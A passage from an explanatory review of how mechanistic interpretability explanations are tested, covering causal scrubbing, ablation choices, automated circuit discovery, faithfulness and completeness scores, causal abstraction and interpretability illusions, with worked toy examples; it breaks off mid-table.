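A reader of the forum post objected that two very different functions can have the same loss. Suppose a model has learned to output sin(x), and someone tests it on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed model that outputs cos(x) would have about the same mean squared error, so the hypothesis would score 100% even though the swaps had changed the function. The reader proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original outputs instead.

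One of the researchers replied that any measure can be used, and that someone who wants to explain why the model outputs sin(x) should measure the distance from sin(x). He argued that matching outputs would still not solve the whole problem, because a model could add sin(x) twice and subtract it once. A hypothesis with a single sin(x) component would match the output exactly but miss the other two components. Comparing outputs also requires explaining the model's noise. These are fair points, but the objection still applies to any score that uses loss alone.

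### Dependence on the dataset

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because they permit the same swaps. Strongly correlated features are also hard to tell apart. The bracket hypothesis that ignored the first bracket scored 88%, and a reader could not tell from that score that it misdescribed the counting heads.

The dataset must also contain suitable inputs to swap in. If a hypothesis concerns passages with particular names at several exact positions, there may be only one such passage and nothing to swap it with. Continuous quantities cause a related problem because the algorithm requires exactly equal values, so it will not swap inputs on which a feature is only approximately the same.

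### How researchers received the test

Alexandre Variengien applied causal scrubbing to a circuit he and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. The circuit picks the correct name to end sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Under mean ablation, it kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Under causal scrubbing, it kept 50%, or 22% with stricter claims about where the heads get their inputs. The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien thought the preference dropped partly because resampling was more destructive here, and partly because causal scrubbing tests individual paths, whereas the earlier test kept or removed whole components. He became less confident in the explanation, but not enough to strongly question the paper's claims.

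Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote a few months later that he no longer knew whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, he wrote that the negative results had helped persuade the group to give up interpretability work. He thought few others had taken up the test because it is awkward to implement, makes explanations look bad, and serves a goal that the field does not prioritise. Another researcher replied that people had used it with some success on very small models, including ones trained on modular arithmetic.

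Mean ablation is still common in circuit research. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses it to measure both how well a circuit works alone and how much of the behaviour remains without it.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published unusually readable circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and compared their validation with causal scrubbing. They trained small transformers on Python code, forcing most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

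They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at a target level, usually 0.15, with every other node fixed at its average over the training data. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar training loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability.

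The researchers worked out three circuits by hand. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the circuit, because the prediction concerned the whole model on inputs outside the original task.

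Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe their circuits as "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". They divide the standard into two requirements:

- **Activations with the same meaning should be interchangeable.** The researchers tested a version of this by restricting every node in a circuit to two values. The circuits for some tasks still worked, but others did not. Some nodes carried more than two levels of information, such as whether the text was outside a list, inside one or inside a nested one.
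- **Any normal activation should be able to replace an irrelevant one.** Early experiments showed that this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which tries only a single replacement value.

They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural average value should hurt performance far more often than it helps, so it might make circuits look larger than necessary but is unlikely to make them look better than they are. They also prefer it to activation patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching between them leaves the name in place, so it misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation removes the name and so reveals that part.

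Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuit's own nodes and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the tasks fell severely, so the model depends on those nodes. Small circuits do not always pass this check. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 story prompts, and in 14 cases 20 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's prediction almost exactly. Removing those neurons cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word.

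### Pruning can give nodes new roles

A node can be necessary to the model and still behave differently in the extracted circuit. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then compared how individual nodes behaved before and after pruning. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements and helped determine the final punctuation mark. In the original model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether it was a question.

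Drori also invented a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a phrase containing a man's name and "when" after one containing a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of predicting "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but pruning had still assembled a mechanism for a behaviour the model had no reason to learn.

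In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences where the two people had opposite genders, and 77 of 100 runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave it almost none. These circuits probably used the second person's gender and chose the opposite pronoun.

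Drori used zero ablation in these experiments because it produced smaller circuits, but he suspects mean ablation would have been more faithful, so the results do not show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong. They do weaken the argument that unnatural values mostly do harm. That argument applies to an ablation chosen in advance, but pruning searches many combinations and keeps one that helps.

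A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied to Drori's post that, with enough nodes to choose from, the search can remove important ones whose effects cancel in just the way the task requires. He recommended ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly unused nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination. He added that the adversary also needs limits, because otherwise it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

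## Circuit discovery, and scores that depend on how parts are removed

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation that a researcher already has. To find one in a language model, researchers often start by searching for a circuit that produces a particular behaviour. They score a candidate circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. The score therefore depends on both the circuit and what replaces the ablated parts.

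### A circuit built by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand the GPT-2 small circuit that Variengien later tested with causal scrubbing. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means naming the person who receives something. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". They measured success by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

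They traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a component's contribution to chosen later components with its contribution on a different prompt. They first found the attention heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that influence those, and so on. The finished circuit has 26 heads and three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
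2. S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer later attention away from "John", the subject.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

If this account is right, mentioning Mary twice should confuse the model. When the researchers added a sentence that repeated her name, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

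Ablating all three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, which the researchers call backup name movers, took over their function.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour and still omit a backup component, so Wang and colleagues defined three scores. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated, and C ∖ K is the circuit without the components in a set K.

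- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small for every set K of components in C. The circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there should be some set K for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large. In other words, v should matter at least when certain other components are missing.

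Suppose a model has three heads. X and Y do the same job, and the logit difference is 4 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. Z does nothing.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimality score of the least useful head |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| X and Y | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| X, Y and Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The first is incomplete, because removing X leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still has Y. In the second, removing X alone changes nothing, but removing X after Y has been removed lowers the logit difference by 4, so both heads count as necessary. The third includes a useless head.

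The IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, which gives the 87% score mentioned earlier. Every component passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the model's logit difference. A full completeness check was infeasible because even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a greedy search for damaging subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit and the model can therefore respond very differently when the same heads are removed from both.

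Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the correct answer. Random ablations easily showed that this circuit was incomplete, but its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse description of the model.

### Automatic search

Finding a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching experiments. It treats the model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. Such graphs are large. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 80,581 edges in Pythia-410m, a 410-million-parameter language model.

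ACDC starts with the full graph and pairs of prompts, one normal and one corrupted so that it lacks the information the task needs. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Replace the activation on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much the output changes, usually with KL divergence.
3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
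4. Move to the next edge and repeat.

Each removal affects later tests. In the example above, a greedy search that tests X first removes it, because the model works without it. Y then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. Testing Y first would remove Y and keep X. Both circuits are faithful, but each omits half of the mechanism.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effect of every edge at once, using the gradient shortcut described earlier. It then keeps the edges with the highest scores. A variant, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with integrated gradients. Another approach learns a mask, a set of numbers that control which components keep their normal activations. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to ablate as much of the model as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

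*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding and scoring a circuit for the IOI task took about one minute with EAP and 55 minutes with ACDC.

### How far the scores move

Miller and colleagues reviewed the ablation methods in seven published studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored three published circuits, varying several choices:

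- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives.
- **Replacement value.** They compared mean ablation with resampling ablation.
- **Token positions.** Some circuits specify where in the sentence each head matters. A test can respect those positions or treat a head the same way everywhere.
- **Metric.** The score can measure the logit difference, the probability of the correct answer or how often the answer is correct.

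The IOI circuit's original score of 87% came from mean ablation of nodes at specified positions. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the correct name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. This is worrying because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so the edge test fits their claim better. Resampling generally gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring token positions also lowered scores. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the correct one.

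The other circuits' scores also depended on the ablation method. A circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model scored much higher under mean ablation of edges than under resampling. Another circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Ablating the whole model with mean values left its accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resampling gave 0%, because each replacement prompt named an athlete from a different sport, and its activations steered the model to that sport. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, so a low score does not refute its main claim.

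A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores. The IOI circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on some prompts.

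*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that some scores were still extreme when it searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so using one circuit for every prompt cannot explain all of them. In one case, the error was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 when the circuit was allowed more edges. The paper attributes most poor scores on single prompts to how the measure interacts with the distribution of edge effects, rather than to missing edges. An extreme score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit lacks something important.

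### The ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts does not determine a single best circuit. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy.

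Either answer can be correct, depending on whether the task includes keeping track of position. An earlier evaluation compared circuits found by resampling with a reference circuit based on zero ablation, and three search algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When the reference was also based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same choice arises for the IOI task. Researchers can use zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next, or mean ablation to hold that fixed and isolate the choice between names. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only alongside its ablation method, and scores from different methods are not comparable.

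Seth and colleagues showed how much the removal method can affect the ranking of search algorithms. They scored six circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small twice, once replacing the activations outside each circuit with those from a corrupted prompt and once setting them to zero. A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour.

| Search algorithm | Corrupted-prompt score | Zero-ablation score |
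|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP (gradients along an adaptive path) | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T (splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| IBCircuit (learned mask) | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |

EAP-GP ties for first in one column and comes fifth in the other. ACDC scores low partly because the test forced its edges into a fixed number of components.

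CD-T scored well in both columns, but none of its top 15 components were among the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a method has found the previously identified mechanism. The mismatch does not show that the two circuits conflict, because twelve of the 15 components were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had not investigated in detail.

### Replacement values fitted to the task

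Li and Janson's optimal ablation offers a principled way to choose the replacement. For a component A, it uses the constant

a* = argmin_a E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the model's output on input X, M_A(X, a) is its output with A set to *a*, and L measures the difference between them. In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

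They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage on average than a*. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, and a* is by definition at least as good as any other constant. Resampling draws from many values, so its expected damage is an average of the damage each value would do as a constant, which cannot be lower than the damage from a*. The circuits they found with optimal ablation were smaller and had lower loss than those found with earlier ablation methods.

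However, a fitted constant can carry information that holds for the whole task, though not about which input the model is processing. In the earlier ablation example, the part's activation was 4 or 8, and the next step output 2 either way. Optimal ablation would pick 4 or 8 and leave the output unchanged. This would correctly show that the output does not depend on which input the model received. But a circuit without this part still outputs 2 only because the fitted constant supplies a suitable value.

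Mean ablation also keeps facts about the task, but gradient descent can find values the component never produces in normal use. The risk is greater for circuits, where the method may fit constants for many ablated parts. Testing on new prompts from the same task would not remove this risk, because the same constants would help there too. A useful check is to ablate the circuit as well and measure how well the constants perform alone.

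Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation does not eliminate misleading information, since any replacement value may convey something to the rest of the model. They also point out that activations patched in from a matched prompt may still contain useful information about the original input, because the two prompts usually share most of their words.

### Statistical tests and difficult inputs

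A percentage does not indicate how good a circuit has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements into statistical tests with a pass or fail result. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the original model's performance.
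- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They tested two circuits that engineers had built into small transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. The four were the IOI circuit, the Python documentation circuit, an induction circuit that continues repeated text, and a "greater-than" circuit that completes a range of years with a later year.

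The built-in circuits behaved as the tests require. Shi and colleagues report that, of the other four, the induction circuit passed two of the three tests and the documentation circuit passed minimality. None of the four fully matched the ideal, although all were very different from random parts of the network. Removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

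These tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against that assumption. A pass therefore means that the data did not reveal a fault, and a circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Shi and colleagues also devised more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random circuits. These can show that the circuit is better than a random selection of edges, but the result depends on the size and type of the random circuits.

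Tests based on typical inputs can also miss rare failures. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that searched for such failures in the IOI circuit and found that it failed systematically on certain types of input, including harmless ones. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst-case as well as average performance. Even a search that finds no failures does not rule them out, which would take a formal certificate covering every input in a defined range.

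### Different data, different circuits

A circuit that describes how a model performs a task should still work when the wording of the prompts changes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four tasks in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made 32 versions of the tasks by changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. For example, one change to the IOI task was to mention three people instead of two. They searched for a circuit on each version, then tested it on related versions.

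In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Circuits for continuing repeated sequences transferred both ways in every pair, but those for IOI did so in only 3 of 21 pairs. In another task, the model had to recall which object was in a particular box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

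A one-way transfer may mean that the model uses different mechanisms for the two versions, or that it uses one mechanism for both and needs extra parts for the harder version. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence of different mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a good score can conceal a mixture. They combined arithmetic problems with the box task and searched for a single circuit:

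| Data used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The combined circuit did at least as well as each specialised one. But 15% of its edges appeared only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, so it was mostly two circuits joined. A researcher who saw only the combined scores could easily describe a shared mechanism that the model does not have. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism.

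Circuits can differ even when the prompts follow the same template. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a measure of its variability. One such measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used this measure on a copying task with sequences of unrelated words. They ran ACDC on Pythia models, using fresh samples of words that had similar frequencies in the models' training data. The average Jaccard index was 0.80 for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and 0.39 for the largest, with 1.4 billion. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency range.

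Seth and colleagues found greater stability when they used EAP-IG to select whole heads and MLPs. Across six models and two tasks, the average index between repeated searches ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the methods and tasks differ. However, a list of components can stay stable while the connections between them change.

### Connections the search never selected

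Many studies search for individual edges but test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in it. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation. For example, if ACDC selects only the edge from head X to head Y, a source-level test also lets X influence every other later component, while an edge-level test keeps only that edge.

They compared the two tests on the edges that ACDC had selected for all the word-frequency conditions. With only these edges kept, the largest model answered correctly about 12% of the time. Also keeping the other outgoing edges of the same components raised this to about 97%. The difference was smallest in the smallest model, at 22 percentage points. A circuit can therefore score well on a source-level test because of edges that are not in it.

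Miller and colleagues found the opposite for the IOI circuit, where edge ablation produced higher scores than node ablation. Both tests are still needed. Extra connections can raise or lower the score, so a claim about particular edges needs a test that uses only those edges.

### Evidence that many circuits share one mechanism

Finding different circuits does not prove that a model uses different mechanisms. If several routes can carry the same signal, a greedy search may keep a different route each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this explains most of the variation in their copying experiments.

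They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using words of different frequencies. Although the edges varied, a circuit found on one sample was 99–102% as accurate on another sample from the same frequency range as on the sample it came from. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five word-frequency conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was unreliable.

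The researchers also took edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition and added them to the edges common to all five. The average gain in the other conditions was 81–97% as large as the gain in the condition where ACDC had found the edges. If these edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly in that condition. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to singular and plural subjects gave similar results.

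To check that their method could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. One marker signalled that the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In all six, the method found a circuit for each rule with little overlap between them, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

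This control greatly strengthens the argument, but it used small models with two clearly separated mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they might miss subtler differences, such as a model using the same edge at different positions in the text. A further test swapped internal activations between prompts with common and rare words. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the model had probably already computed most of its answer, so they reveal little about the steps that produced it.

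The results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the structure of the prompts as well as the words. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and still 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same job, and testing each circuit on the other's data is more informative. Even a successful transfer can mislead, because a circuit that contains two mechanisms can pass the test on both sets of data.

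## Several incompatible explanations that pass the same test

A circuit identifies components and connections, but not what the components compute. Causal abstraction, a framework for claims about both, defines when an algorithm that people can follow counts as a correct simplification of a network. Unlike causal scrubbing, it also tests swaps that should change the answer.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

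Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the mathematics. Their alignment between an algorithm and a network has two parts:

- a division of the network's activations into groups, one for each variable in the algorithm, plus a group that the explanation ignores;
- a function for each group that translates its activations into a value of the matching variable.

An intervention fixes some values by hand. Let τ translate the network's whole state into the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention *i* that the alignment can translate,

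τ(L under i) = H under ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input, replace one group's activations with those from a source input, and make the matching swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

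The small network from the causal scrubbing example, which outputs A − B, shows how this works. Count an output above ½ as "yes, the inputs differ". The true hypothesis, called "gates" here, is that A detects at least one 1, B detects two, and the answer is yes when only A's condition holds. The false one, called "copies", is that A carries x₁ and B carries x₂. Here are four swaps with (1, 0) as the base input:

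| Source | Unit swapped | Network | Gates | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | no | no | no |
| (0, 1) | A | yes | yes | no |
| (0, 1) | B | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 1) | B | no | no | no |

The gates explanation agrees with the network on all 32 combinations of base, source and unit, and the copies explanation agrees on 18, or 56%. The copies explanation fails because A is 1 on both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no function can translate A's activation into x₁.

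A network may also spread a variable over many neurons, so that no group of whole neurons matches it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

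A perfect score for one explanation does not rule out others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for rival explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computes whether two inputs differ.

They first ran each possible subnetwork with everything else removed, and found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to label every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate so that the labels fitted the activations from input to output. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

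Some of this freedom comes from deciding which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and its activation is the number of them that are 1. If activations of 1 and 2 both count as 1, the neuron is an "at least one" gate, but if only an activation of 2 does, it is a "both" gate. The labels of later neurons must be consistent with this choice, but many combinations remain possible.

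Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for the task and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

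They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209.

The counts from the experiments on network size are too low, because the researchers checked only the sparser circuits. But the researchers also counted two explanations as incompatible if they placed the same algorithm in different neurons. When two neurons carry the same signal, both placements may be correct. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in language models, where different circuits appeared to share one mechanism. Redundant neurons do not explain why two different algorithms both matched the network perfectly.

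Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could accept multiple explanations as long as each is useful for prediction or control. They could adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They could also check each explanation against several kinds of evidence. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues also question whether a unique explanation is always possible. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

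### Why an unrestricted map can fit almost any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm that solves a task can then be perfectly aligned with every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

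- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs never produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, some set of activations would make the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
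- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use activations the network produces on actual inputs, including inputs with earlier swaps.

Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption if their activations are exact real numbers. The small network above does not satisfy it, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations. This is why no map could make the copies explanation pass the test.

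A tiny change to the network removes that obstacle. Suppose A is 1.01 instead of 1 on the input (1, 0). The network's answers stay the same, but a map can now give all four inputs different coordinates:

| Input | Activations (A, B) | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

If the base is (0, 1) and we copy in the first coordinate from (1, 0), the new coordinates are (1, 1), which the map converts back to A = 1 and B = 1. The network outputs "no", as the copies explanation predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted answer, so an explanation that scored 56% now scores 100%.

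The network does not use the difference of 0.01. The map converts that difference into a change of 1 in unit B, a step the network does not perform. A rotation could not do this, because swapping rotated coordinates moves the activations no further than the distance between the two original states. That distance is 0.01 here, so the output would stay close to 1.

The general proof relies on the same freedom. The map gives each state new coordinates, each of which alone identifies the input. A swap then usually creates a combination of coordinates that the network never produces. The map can assign any unused activations to this combination, so it can use ones that lead to the algorithm's answer, which in effect makes it a lookup table of those answers. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

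### Perfect alignment with untrained models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test whether one can be found, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps.

In one task, a network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the algorithm's intermediate steps were much harder to find in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of those steps depended on the choice of map. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

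The researchers then tested the IOI task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the answer. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet the non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size.

These random models fall outside the theorem because they cannot solve the task. One likely reason for their high scores is that the test measures outputs after a swap, and the map can insert activations that the model would not have produced.

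The maps did have limits. An algorithm for the vector task that carries the first vector forward scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small to align this algorithm. In the IOI task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names, so testing on new names is a useful check.

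### What could justify a restriction

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, and results from the 410-million-parameter model give this some support. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training, even before the model could do the task. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring the linear map. Its accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, so it may also have learned part of the task. Relying on linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly. But there is evidence that language models represent some concepts non-linearly, such as the days of the week, which they arrange in a circle.

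They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. A similar debate arose over probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or penalising complex probes, but never settled on a standard.

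Another reason to prefer linear maps is that many parts of a transformer begin by multiplying activations by a weight matrix, so they can read a linear coordinate directly. If only an eight-layer map can extract some information from the activations, later parts of the model may be unable to use it. However, a later layer does not necessarily use every linear coordinate it could read.

### A direction that opens a dormant pathway

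*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swaps along a single straight direction can also create a mechanism, an effect the paper calls an interpretability illusion. The direction used for the swap combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but barely varies.

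Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden activations, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x because h₂ is always zero. x reaches the output only through h₃, and nothing uses h₁.

The illusion takes place in the plane of h₁ and h₂, while h₃ keeps its original value. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so that (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0) for the base and (5, 0) for the source. Take the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. A state's position along v is its dot product with v, which is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source. Patching along v moves the base by the difference:

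(1, 0) + (4/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)

The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced the input.

| Part patched | (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
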